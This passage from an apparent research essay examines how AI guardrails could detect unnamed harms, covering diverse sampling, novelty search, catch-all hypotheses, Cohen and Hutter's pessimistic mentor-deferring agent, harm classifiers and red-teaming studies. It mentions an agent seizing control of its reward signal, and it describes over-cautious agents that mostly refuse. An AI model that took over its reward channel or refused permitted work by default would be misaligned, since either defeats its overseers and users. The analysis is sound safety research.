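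The poison hypothesis could still lose to another hypothesis in its own cell. The hypothesis that the microbe gives farm workers a mild rash also concerns rapid effects on people, and it may well be more plausible. If the system ranked the hypotheses in each cell by their harm scores, the poison would rank above the rash, but the search would again depend on the definition of harm, and the monopoly hypothesis would score zero in its cell. Finer cells would separate the rash from the poison without that definition, but having more cells requires more search.

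### Adding exploration to amortized samplers

GFlowNets miss modes because training corrects only the routes it visits. Three recent methods change which routes training visits, and none requires a definition of harm.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* adds a helper to the main sampler. The helper's reward for an object is the ordinary reward plus a multiple of the main sampler's training loss on that object, so the helper favors objects the main sampler gets wrong. The main sampler then trains on a mixture of its own objects and the helper's. The faulty network gave the poison hypothesis a probability of one in a million when the posterior was 0.004. If there were only one way to build that hypothesis, the loss on it would be the squared logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities, or about 69. Familiar hypotheses have a loss near zero, so a loss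 of 69 is a strong signal. However, the helper has to build the hypothesis once before its loss can be measured.

The method's best result came from strings of balanced brackets. In 16,000 draws at a length of 48, the main sampler produced 7,553 distinct valid strings, against 54 after ordinary training. At a length of 24, ordinary training did better, with 15,309 against 7,770. The paper also tested another helper, rewarded for novelty. The two helpers performed about equally on grids, but with the novelty-seeking helper the main sampler found only 35 valid strings of length 48. The paper's explanation is that a neural network generalises, so it is already accurate on some objects it has never seen, and a novelty-seeking helper wastes effort on them. If this is right, novelty may be a poor guide for samplers that learn, even though it worked well in mazes.

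Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, train several samplers in sequence. After training the first, they freeze it, estimate how much of each object's reward it already accounts for, and train the second on the remainder. Where the first has fully learned a mode, almost no reward remains for the second. To draw from the whole collection, the system picks a sampler with probability proportional to the total reward that sampler has learned, then draws from it.

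The microbe case shows why this is attractive. If the first sampler learns all the harmless hypotheses and misses the three dangers, only those dangers remain, with posteriors of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002. A well-trained second sampler would then draw poison 44 per cent of the time, ruined harvests 33 per cent and the monopoly 22 per cent.

In their practical test, Dall'Antonia and colleagues searched for peptides, short chains of amino acids, that a separate model predicted would kill microbes. At the highest noise setting, a single sampler found an average of 4,958 distinct promising peptides, and a boosted pair found an average of 59,787. Without noise, the averages were 33 and 2,672, but the pair's results varied enormously over the five runs. The outcome also depended on how the second sampler accounted for the first. A variant that added the two samplers' contributions found only 163 peptides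 at the highest noise setting, fewer than a single sampler.

Younis and colleagues train a group of samplers together so that they miss different modes. A classifier learns to predict which sampler produced a given object, and each sampler's reward for an object is multiplied by the predicted probability that the object came from that sampler. A small early difference between two samplers therefore grows until they work in separate regions. In a further version, each sampler also passes objects that fall in another sampler's region to that sampler. If eight samplers each miss a danger half the time, all eight miss it in one run out of 256 when their failures are independent, but in half of runs, as often as a single sampler, when they always fail together.

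On the genome-design task, the version with exchanges found 39 per cent of the optima. Samplers that trained separately found 31 per cent, and the version without exchanges did no better than that. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated modes, adding samplers did not help any of the methods. The difficulty there is reaching a mode at all, and dividing up the territory does not make that easier. A catastrophe that resembles nothing else in the hypothesis space would be hard to find for the same reason.

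Nobody tested any of the three on hypotheses about harm. The experiments used grids, strings, peptides, genomes and, for the loss-guided helper, randomly generated causal graphs. The graphs come closest to hypotheses about the world, because each one is a guess about which variables affect which others. On graphs with 13 variables, the helper reduced the average number of wrong edges from 64.2 to 63.0, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

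### What 200 draws can cover

Suppose a method of this kind worked perfectly and spread its draws evenly over clusters of similar hypotheses, regardless of their posteriors. If there are 50 clusters and each danger fills one of them, each draw has a 1 in 50 chance of landing on a given danger, and the probability that all 200 draws miss it is 0.98^200, or about 0.02. With 5,000 clusters, that probability is 0.9998^200, or about 0.96.

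| How 200 draws fall | Miss poison | Miss harvests | Miss monopoly | Find all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the exact posterior | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Evenly over 50 clusters | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Evenly over 500 clusters | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Evenly over 5,000 clusters | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00006 |

With 50 clusters, broad exploration is much better than ordinary sampling, and it is as likely to find the monopoly as the poison. The advantage disappears once the number of clusters exceeds one divided by the danger's posterior probability, which is 250 for the poison, 333 for the harvests and 500 for the monopoly. Broad exploration can still beat a faulty sampler with more clusters than that. If a network gives the poison hypothesis a probability of one in a million, a search spread over 5,000 clusters is 200 times more likely to draw it.

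An archive that prevented repeats would help only when there are few clusters. If there were 50, the search could visit them all in 50 draws, but if there were 5,000, 200 draws would still cover only 4 per cent of them. A random search needs about 15,000 draws to have a 0.95 probability of finding a given danger among 5,000 clusters.

The number of clusters depends on the descriptor and grows quickly as features are added. The grid with five rows and ten columns has 50 cells. Adding two features with ten values each, perhaps the region affected and how reversible the effect is, would bring the total to 5,000.

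The calculation assumes that every hypothesis in a danger's cluster is about that danger, which is less likely with a coarser descriptor. If only a tenth of the hypotheses in the poison's cluster are about poison, and the search draws from the cluster at random, the chance per draw falls to 1 in 500 and 200 draws miss it with probability 0.67. The descriptor has to be fine enough to separate dangerous hypotheses from harmless ones, but coarse enough for the search to cover the clusters.

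### Who chooses the descriptor

The results of novelty search depend heavily on the descriptor, which someone has to choose. In *Agent Spaces* (2021), Raisbeck, Allen and Lee object that this makes the results depend on what the experimenter believes matters. They quote Lehman and Stanley's advice that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and reply that following it would make it almost impossible to separate the merits of the algorithm from those of the person applying it.

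The objection is serious for a guardrail, because a descriptor can miss an unnamed danger much as a harm predicate can. If no feature of the descriptor concerns who owns or controls anything, the monopoly hypothesis may fall in the same cell as the harmless hypotheses about good harvests, since the crops grow well under both, and the search would not count it as new.

But writing a descriptor requires less foresight than writing a predicate. The predicate will cover the monopoly only if the designer realises that control of food can be a catastrophe. A designer who merely thinks that possible futures differ in ownership can write a descriptor that separates the monopoly from ordinary good harvests, without judging any pattern of ownership to be bad. An economist might include ownership for reasons unrelated to safety.

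Raisbeck and colleagues would prefer a general measure. One candidate compares agents by what they do in each situation on a list, whatever the task. One could similarly compare hypotheses by their predictions on a long list of questions. This requires less judgement, but they concede that choosing and weighting the situations remains somewhat subjective. A list with no question about prices or ownership would again fail to distinguish the monopoly.

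Samplers are also limited in which divisions they can use. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) divides objects among samplers by a rule chosen in advance, such as the number of parts in an object. On a set-building task, this reached the same accuracy in less than half the training steps. Da Silva, Souza and Lahlou also prove in the paper that, for arbitrary rules, deciding whether a half-built object can still end up in its assigned group is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Simple counts avoid this problem. A guardrail could therefore divide hypotheses by length quite easily, but length has little to do with whom a hypothesis endangers. A division by victim might be much harder to enforce while the sampler is still building the hypothesis.

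### Getting lost in a large space

In a maze, walls limit where a robot can go and its final position is only two numbers, so a search for novel positions soon exhausts the easy ones. The space of hypotheses about the world has no such limits. Woolley and Stanley, who are sympathetic to novelty search, write that experience shows it "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". For example, most possible images are noise, and each patch of noise differs from the last. A search for novel hypotheses could similarly fill its archive with varied nonsense.

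Unlike an image search, a guardrail can multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and discard any hypothesis whose result falls below a threshold. This removes nonsense that conflicts with the data or takes too long to describe, but it leaves plausible trivia, such as a thousand hypotheses about the exact shade of the soil, unless the descriptor ignores shade.

Rewarding novelty can also hinder a search when the objective is already a good guide. Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, searched for settings of six parameters that would let simulated nanoparticles destroy a tumour. They scored each candidate on the number of cancer cells left and on novelty, using the nanoparticles' final position as the descriptor. With the heaviest weight on novelty, the search never improved on its random starting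 population. With lighter weights, it was ahead of an ordinary genetic algorithm up to the fourth generation, but the ordinary algorithm had better solutions after ten generations. The experiment was small, with populations of 20 and three starting points, and the descriptor had no obvious connection to killing cancer cells. Still, it suggests that the mazes, which the experimenters designed to be deceptive, are a favourable case for novelty search.

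### Letting people choose among novel finds

Even if the search finds all three dangers, only the poison will satisfy the predicate. The harvest and monopoly hypotheses remain in the recognition gap, so "judging harm afterwards" must mean more than applying the same predicate later.

A person could do the judging. People often recognise a bad outcome that they would not have thought to list, much as Picbreeder's users recognised a skull that none of them had set out to draw. Woolley and Stanley's method uses this ability. Their program shows a person the trails of a group of robots in the maze. The person selects promising ones, then chooses to breed ordinary offspring, run novelty search from the selection, or optimise toward the goal. If the person chooses novelty search, the program searches in the background until it has at least 12 new finds to show. The person's choices give the search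 a direction, which novelty search lacks. Leaving the tedious exploring to the program matters because users of such systems usually tire after 10 to 20 generations.

Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. They needed 6,729 trials on average in the medium maze and 7,481 in the hard one, roughly a quarter as many as novelty search needed alone. Each solution took them about 30 choices and five to seven minutes. They used the novelty option most, for 48 per cent of choices in the medium maze and 59 per cent in the hard one.

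These people could see the whole maze, but Woolley and Stanley argue that this wasn't an unfair advantage, because a directed search with rewards along the correct route had much the same information and still needed over three times as many trials. They think people also notice things that are hard to put into a score, such as a robot that loops back on itself before returning to the right path.

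Hypotheses about a microbe would be harder to judge than trails on a map. A person who gave each one a minute could read 50 in under an hour, but 5,000 would take about 83 hours. Either would be too slow for a guardrail that checks actions as they happen, so people would have to review the hypotheses in advance and give the guardrail the dangerous ones. They would also need to understand what they read. Most readers would see the danger in "one firm controls the world's food", but the same hypothesis might be stated in terms of seed licences and soil chemistry, where only a specialist might notice it.

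## The case for caution about what no search will find

Neither search nor human review can close the representation gap, because a reviewer can judge only the hypotheses that a person or system has stated. Some researchers therefore try to make the system act cautiously. If its list of hypotheses may be incomplete, it can keep to familiar actions or leave unfamiliar decisions to someone else.

### The catch-all hypothesis

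Bayes' rule divides by a sum over every hypothesis, so it gives correct posteriors only if the list of hypotheses is complete. In a debate among statisticians published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), Barnard denied that anyone can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

The philosopher Abner Shimony used the name "catch-all" for the hypothesis that every hypothesis on a list is false. For a doctor considering five diseases, the catch-all is that some other disease is causing the symptoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when researchers discover a new disease, it joins the list, and the catch-all shrinks to the diseases that remain unknown.

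Salmon writes in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that Shimony wanted the catch-all to have a fairly high prior. Experience shows that the theories of serious scientists sometimes succeed, but also that the winning theory was often one nobody had thought of when the debate began.

Updating a prior also requires a likelihood. A named hypothesis makes predictions, but the catch-all covers every theory that nobody has proposed. Some of these theories would predict the data perfectly, others would rule them out, and nobody knows how much weight to give each. Salmon considers the likelihood of the catch-all intractable, since estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

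The missing number can greatly change the catch-all's posterior. With a prior of 0.1, the catch-all has a posterior of about 0.53 if the data are ten times as probable under it as under the named hypotheses together, and about 0.01 if they are a tenth as probable.

Salmon's solution is to compare named theories only with each other. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio of two posteriors, so the catch-all drops out. This suits a scientist who has to choose between two theories, but the better one may still be wrong. In the nineteenth century, neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. Quantum physics later explained them, but at the time it was still part of the catch-all.

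An averaging guardrail cannot use Salmon's solution, because it has to compare a probability with a threshold. If the catch-all has a posterior of 0.1 in the microbe case, the average probability of harm is 0.0034 plus a tenth of the probability of harm under the catch-all. The average could be anywhere from 0.0034 to 0.103. At the looser threshold of 0.01, the guardrail should block the microbe if the probability of harm under the catch-all is above about 7 per cent, and nobody can say whether it is. The rules in the 2024 guardrail paper do use ratios, but they return the harm probability of a named theory and ignore the unnamed ones.

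### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that the catch-all has usually contained the theory that scientists later accepted. Scientists often adopt a theory by ruling out its rivals, which is sound only if they considered the true one. Stanford found that they had repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well. His main cases were nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

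If Stanford is right, there is less comfort in Bengio's hope that a system that has read the scientific literature will miss only what humans have also missed. However, a guardrail doesn't need the true theory if it has some hypothesis that predicts the harm. John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera to a London water pump in 1854, before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Even without germ theory, they could have considered the hypothesis "this water makes people ill", which would have been warning enough. Stanford's argument is therefore stronger evidence that a search will miss theories than that it will miss dangers.

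Ludwig Fahrbach has a serious reply to arguments of this kind. He argues that scientific work has grown so fast that most of it is recent, and that the best-supported theories have survived this period largely intact, so old failures are a poor sample for predicting new ones. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives.

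Fahrbach's reply seems convincing for the chemistry of common poisons, which an enormous amount of research has tested. It is less reassuring about the effects of a new kind of organism, which hardly anyone has studied.

### Expecting to learn of new possibilities

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson study decision-makers who may have overlooked something. One of their examples, which resembles the microbe, is a moth that Australians released in the 1920s to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist might have asked only whether the moth would eat the cactus, without considering that the moth could become a pest itself. The moth eradicated the cactus, but other species that Australians imported to control pests turned out badly.

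Steele and Stefánsson call the discovery of such possibilities awareness growth. It can divide a known possibility into more specific ones or add one that is incompatible with everything on the list. They doubt that anyone can reason with a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because defining it would require grasping possibilities that nobody can articulate. They use a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the decision-maker suspects she has left out and may later be able to describe. She can give it a probability and a value based on experience, such as the record of unforeseen effects from earlier technologies.

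They find no general rule for how beliefs should change when a new possibility appears, but they argue for a rule about expecting one, which they call Awareness Reflection. If someone predicts that by a certain date she will be aware of more possibilities and nothing else will have changed, her present probability for any claim should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have then. So if she expects to become more worried, she should already be more worried.

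This rule could apply to a guardrail that has missed all three dangers in its search and puts the probability of harm from the microbe at 0.0001. Suppose its designers predict that a month of review by soil scientists would leave this estimate unchanged with probability 0.9 and raise it to 0.02 with probability 0.1. The guardrail should now use the average, about 0.0021, which would block the release if the threshold were 0.001. The designers need a reliable forecast of how often such reviews find something, but they don't need to describe what the soil scientists might find. The rule also doesn't apply if the review could distort the designers' judgement, for example because the seller of the microbe pays for it.

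### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid dangers that its designers cannot describe. Michael Cohen later co-wrote the 2024 guardrail paper. The agent is a reinforcement learner, meaning it acts to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. A mentor, either a person or a computer policy that the designers trust, can choose an action for it.

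The agent keeps a posterior over models of the world. At each step it gathers models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a fixed fraction β, such as 0.95. It then calculates how much reward each plan would bring under each of these models, and prefers the plan whose lowest reward is highest.

Suppose such an agent runs a farm and can either sow as usual or add the microbe. Under its best model, usual sowing is worth 0.5 and adding the microbe is worth 0.8. A second model matches the first on everything that has happened so far and on usual sowing, but it predicts zero reward forever once anyone releases the microbe. It contains nothing about poison, famine or monopoly. If both models are in the set, the worst case is 0.5 for usual sowing and 0 for the microbe, so the agent sows as usual.

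An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. Then it adds a random positive number to the worst-case value of its own best plan. If the mentor's value is still higher, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero. On the farm, the agent might draw the optimistic model and a mentor who would release the microbe, which gives a value of 0.8. If the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent then defers with probability 0.15.

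Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, this agent never causes an unprecedented event in its whole lifetime, because either the mentor causes the event first or it does not happen.

The proof uses a twin of the true model, like the second model on the farm. The twin makes the same predictions as the truth until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, the data cannot favour one over the other, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. The posterior of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far, which was also the basis of Proposition 4.5 in the guardrail paper. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays in the set, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

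(1 − β) ÷ (prior of the twin)

The theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers. It also assumes that some program, within certain limits of time and memory, could determine whether the agent's next action causes the event, given that action and the agent's history. Nobody has to write this program or know which one it is.

This makes the method useful against the representation gap. A program does not need terms for an unknown soil process if it can pick out the actions that would disrupt that process. A simple event may be enough, such as "someone releases an engineered microbe outdoors", because it includes the unknown danger along with many harmless cases. But the agent still needs a set of models rich enough to contain both the true model and the twin. The set of all computable models is rich enough, but no computer could work through it, and Cohen and Hutter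 say their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

### The mentor and the reward

Cohen and Hutter's method replaces the list of harms with a mentor and a reward signal, and designers have to get both right. Their agent needs a reward that it tries to avoid losing, whereas Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs data that contain information about harm.

The theorem places no limit on what the mentor does. A mentor who sees no danger in the microbe might release it, and a release would then no longer be unprecedented. If the next harvest was good, the reward would rule out the twin that predicted immediate ruin, and the agent might release more, even if the soil was going to fail in the tenth year. If the harm was a monopoly and the reward measured crop yields, the reward might never fall.

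Still, trusting a mentor to act safely is easier than trusting one to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out. They also prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do approaches zero, provided that a program within the same limits could tell what the mentor would never do. This protects well against strange plans that only a machine would devise, but less well against mistakes that people readily make, such as releasing a promising species.

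The agent may also try to seize control of the reward signal. If it believes that its reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, its best plan would be to take over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism would discourage this, because the agent would also consider a model in which reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied, and a takeover would bring little reward under that model. They describe this argument as informal and do not claim that it settles the matter.

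### How caution becomes paralysis

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the agent uses Bengio's suggested prior of 2^−L, and the event takes only 20 bits to describe. The twin then has about a millionth of the true model's prior. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise the true model's posterior. But it would not raise the twin's probability relative to the true model's, because the two make identical predictions until the event. Even if the true model's probability were close to 1, to keep the risk of a broken precedent below 5 per cent, the set could leave out at most one part in 20 million of the agent's beliefs.

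Cohen and Hutter's argument that the agent would be useful assumes much less pessimism than the guarantee requires. They suggest that people very often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit them. But if the prior of the twin is one in a million, the bound on the risk at β = 0.99 is 10,000, which guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. With β high enough for the guarantee, the agent could exploit only patterns of which it was almost completely certain. Less pessimism might prevent most disasters in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

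Raising β brings more imagined disasters into the set. For an agent that remembers its entire history, every action is the first of some kind, even if it is only the first sowing after a particular sequence of weather. For each such action, there is a model in which it leads to ruin. Most of these models have long descriptions and tiny priors, so a moderate β excludes them. As β approaches 1, the set may include a disaster for every available plan, including doing nothing. All the plans then have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

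The mentor gets the agent out of this paralysis. When the mentor takes an action and the reward stays positive, the result refutes the models that predicted immediate ruin from that action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero over time and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They cannot say how long this takes, and they know of no finite-time performance bounds for environments this general.

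Without a mentor, extreme caution mostly produces refusals, as it did in the exploding-bandit experiment. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett (2003), in which agents that always assumed the worst did more harm than good.

In *Vindication*, Shimony had a related worry that scientists would never learn anything if they let the suspicion of some unspecified bias undermine every test of a hypothesis. He recommended investigating specific suspicions, such as a possible fault in how an experimenter chose a sample. For the microbe, this might mean a trial in a sealed greenhouse. A trial can also reveal effects that nobody had listed, if they appear in the greenhouse and somebody is measuring them.

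### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing is safe only if the default is safe. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone choosing between the beach and a day at home, who suspects that she has overlooked some kind of weather. Staying at home is a safe default because she expects a relaxing day there whatever the weather, even if she doesn't know what she has overlooked.

Sowing as usual is a similar default if ordinary harvests are adequate and the microbe will still be available next year. It stops being safe if a blight is destroying the usual crop, because refusing the microbe or waiting for a review could then lead to famine. A guardrail therefore has to estimate what will happen if it refuses, as well as the effects of the proposed action, and its list of hypotheses about refusing may be just as incomplete.

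Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can name, yet decide against it because of outcomes she can't name. They show that that choice is consistent with maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

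Suppose spraying is 10 units better than refraining if one of the named outcomes occurs (probability 0.8) and 50 units worse if something unforeseen happens (probability 0.2). The expected advantage of spraying is 8 − 10 = −2, so she should refrain. But unchecked warming may also have unforeseen effects. If these reduce the disadvantage of spraying in the unforeseen case to 30 units, the expected advantage is 8 − 6 = 2, and she should go ahead. Her decision depends on how much worse the unforeseen effects of spraying are than those of refraining.

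Some systems have no neutral option. LawZero's guardrail compares each answer with silence, which is a reasonable default for a system that answers questions. A system that runs a power grid cannot safely default to doing nothing, because leaving every switch where it is could black out a hospital. Its designers would have to prepare a fallback, such as a simple control program that engineers have tested for years, and make sure the system can still switch to it in an emergency.

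Deferring also requires a mentor with enough time. If a guardrail checks 10,000 actions a day and defers on 1 per cent of them, the mentor has to make 100 decisions a day, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. The mentor may start to approve requests without reading them, or the owners may lower β to reduce the number of requests. Lowering β increases the share of its beliefs that the agent can ignore, and doubling that share doubles the bound on the probability that the agent breaks a precedent.

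## Does a definition of harm recognise kinds it was not written for?

Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous leads to constant refusals or an overworked mentor, so a guardrail needs some way to tell which unfamiliar outcomes are harmful. The main objection to harm-directed search is that it can't do this, because it finds only what its harm predicate already covers. In the microbe example, this objection holds for the monopoly hypothesis, which had a harm score of zero and so never appeared in a draw that assumed harm. But that predicate was a single narrow sentence about deaths, and a designer could also define harm by a list, by labelled examples, or by a broader sentence that allows several readings. Broad exploration also needs a definition of harm once the search is over, so the choice matters there too.

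### Lists of harms

Many guardrails that companies already use rely on lists of harms. These guardrails are much simpler than a Bayesian guardrail and only decide whether a message or image is acceptable. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, compare several. Meta's Llama Guard has 14 categories of harm and Google's ShieldGemma has 6. AIR-BENCH, a benchmark that combines the rules of many real policies, has 314. Piao and colleagues note that even this list cannot handle a risk outside it. Users of Llama Guard can switch a category off, but larger changes require retraining.

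Anyone can read a list of harms and see what is missing. An economist might notice that it omits monopolies, and a designer could then add them. But until then, a search directed by the list scores the monopoly hypothesis zero, so it fails to recognise a kind of harm the list was not written for. Ending the list with "any other serious harm" helps only if the system has some other way to decide what is serious.

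*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, defines harm by comparing outcomes instead of listing kinds of harm. It gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility for what would normally happen. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose ordinary farming has a utility of 0.6, which is also the default, and the monopoly has a utility of 0.3. Releasing the microbe then counts as harm, although the definition doesn't mention monopolies.

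However, somebody had to give the monopoly a utility of 0.3. If the utilities came from crop yields alone, the monopoly might score 0.8 and count as a benefit. Such a definition covers every harm that lowers the utility, including harms nobody has named, but it misses any harm that the utility scale doesn't measure.

### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and scores a new case by what it has in common with them, so nobody has to write down what the harmful cases share. It may therefore recognise a kind of harm that its designers never considered, if that kind resembles the ones they did consider.

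One way to test this is to remove a kind of harm from a classifier's training examples and see whether it still flags that harm. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, using a small classifier that detects unsafe requests to chatbots. They picked four topics at random and trained one version with them and one without. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

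| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Three of the four scores hardly changed. The dataset assigns topics only to unsafe requests, so these scores probably involve no false alarms. If so, the classifier caught about 77 per cent of copyright requests when its training included that topic and about 45 per cent when it did not.

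The drop for copyright is more informative than the three successes. When Islam and Surdeanu removed disinformation from the training data, they left in a closely related topic, misinformation that causes material harm. None of the remaining topics resembles copyright as closely, and a request to copy a protected text may sound harmless. The monopoly hypothesis may sound harmless too, since the crops grow well and every step might be legal. The underlying language model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about violence and fraud before its safety training, so these topics were new only in that it had no labelled examples of them.

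A classifier can also generalise too broadly about what counts as harm. Islam and Surdeanu tested theirs on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The same design wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of them after training on one dataset and 40 per cent after training on another.

Piao and colleagues found that the training method also matters. They wrote five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and had people label 62 pairs of images under each. The strictest policy bans things that the next strictest allows, such as a picture of a kiss. A general model given the strictest policy judged the images with an F1 of 70. Ordinary training on labels from the next strictest policy reduced this to 58, so learning one definition made the model worse at applying a broader one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers give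 the correct verdict, raised the score from 70 to 74. With so few images, small differences mean little, but a drop of 12 points is large enough to take seriously.

Classifiers detect some harms better than others, even among harms that appear in published rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on categories from the safety policies of real platforms and found that the standard deviation of F1 scores across categories was generally above 10 points. It attributes this variation to risks that developers had under-represented.

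The charge is therefore only partly right about classifiers, which can recognise an unlisted harm if it resembles their examples but may miss it otherwise. Even a weak resemblance could be enough for a directed search to find a hypothesis, because conditioning on harm raises the probability of any hypothesis with an above-average score.

### Looking at outcomes before defining harm

People can choose better examples for the classifier after seeing what a system does. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in red-teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful behaviour. Automated red-teaming at the time usually started with a ready-made classifier. Casper and colleagues objected that developers who can already detect a failure can filter it out, so finding more examples of it has limited value.

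They instead began by collecting varied outputs from a language model. People labelled these outputs, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. Only then did they run an automated search for inputs that made the model produce outputs the classifier identified as failures.

In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues searched for obviously false statements by GPT-3. They had planned to label statements as true or false by common knowledge, but the outputs included many opinions, vague remarks and obscure claims, so they added a third label, "neither". People labelled 20,000 statements, 60 per cent of them as true, 22 per cent as false and 18 per cent as neither. For comparison, Casper and colleagues ran the same search with a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims.

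| Classifier | Outputs it called false before the search | Outputs it called false after the search | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own labelled outputs | 30% | 74% | Mostly political statements, on subjects common in misinformation |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text with no apparent tendency to be false |

The search had found text that the ready-made classifier misjudged, although the classifier did better by its own measure. A search for hypotheses about harm could likewise spend its budget on ones that the predicate overrates. Casper and colleagues had similar trouble when they replaced the human labels with labels from ChatGPT.

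The classifier trained on the model's own outputs also seems to have recognised falsehoods about a subject that was rare in its examples. Among the statements that people labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats, yet the search led to false statements about both. This is encouraging, but the 74 per cent figure comes from the classifier itself, which correctly identified only 44 per cent of false statements in validation. Political falsehoods were also a new subject for the classifier rather than a new kind of failure.

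The "neither" label is closer to what a guardrail needs, because people discovered a gap in their definition by looking at varied outputs. Someone who read varied hypotheses about the microbe might similarly notice the monopoly and add it to the predicate. Variety also mattered in the last stage, where the search produced the same input in 61 of 100 samples when it had no reward for varied inputs.

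Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how a team at Microsoft deals with harms that nobody has defined. They argue that benchmarks cannot cover these harms because benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm". When a system has new abilities, the team explores what could go wrong, defines new categories of harm and builds tests for them. For example, recent language models seemed likely to be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so the team examined whether criminals could use one to automate scams. The team also studied how chatbots respond to people in distress and is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

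This account gives some support to both approaches. People defined the new categories after considering what a system could do, which favours exploring first. But the team also recommends starting from the possible consequences of a failure and working back to its causes, which is a search toward harm, though one where the searchers can revise what counts as harm as they go. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their experience rather than an experiment, so their account can't show how many of the new categories a well-written list would have included.

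They also warn that language models judge simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has relied on experts. An automated predicate may therefore misjudge a hypothesis about seed licences or soil chemistry even if its definition of harm covers the case.

### Definitions in words

Designers can change a written definition without retraining the classifier. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A designer who had just thought of monopolies could add a question about them the same day. Bengio also prefers a written specification, because he thinks it would be impractical to have people label enough situations to convey what they want.

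Calvi and colleagues tested the classifier on unfamiliar definitions by writing 52 narrow categories of harm whose names and boundaries differed from those in its training. For each category, they included passages that matched it and passages about a neighbouring harm, so the classifier could not succeed by flagging everything unpleasant. Before any safety training, the model never reported a violation. After training on public datasets, it caught 46 per cent of the matching passages, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. After further training on examples that contrast similar harms, it caught 95 per cent, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell to 76 per cent. On a separate test, the finished classifier, which blends several trained models, had an F1 of 91.3, and a larger model that reasons before answering had an F1 of 94.1.

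These scores are good, but most of the harms were not wholly new. The 52 categories belong to 12 broad groups, 10 of which have a loose counterpart in the training data. More importantly, somebody had written a question for every harm in the test. The results show that a classifier can apply a definition soon after a person writes it, but not how it would classify the monopoly hypothesis if the only question were whether the outcome is harmful.

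A classifier may also depend less on the wording of its rules than its designers suppose. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave three models a list of rules and content that broke at least one of them, then deleted only the rules it broke, which made the content acceptable. A general-purpose model changed its verdict to "safe" in 64 per cent of cases, and a version that reasons step by step in 82 per cent. DynaGuard, which was built specifically to apply written rules, did so in only 36 per cent.

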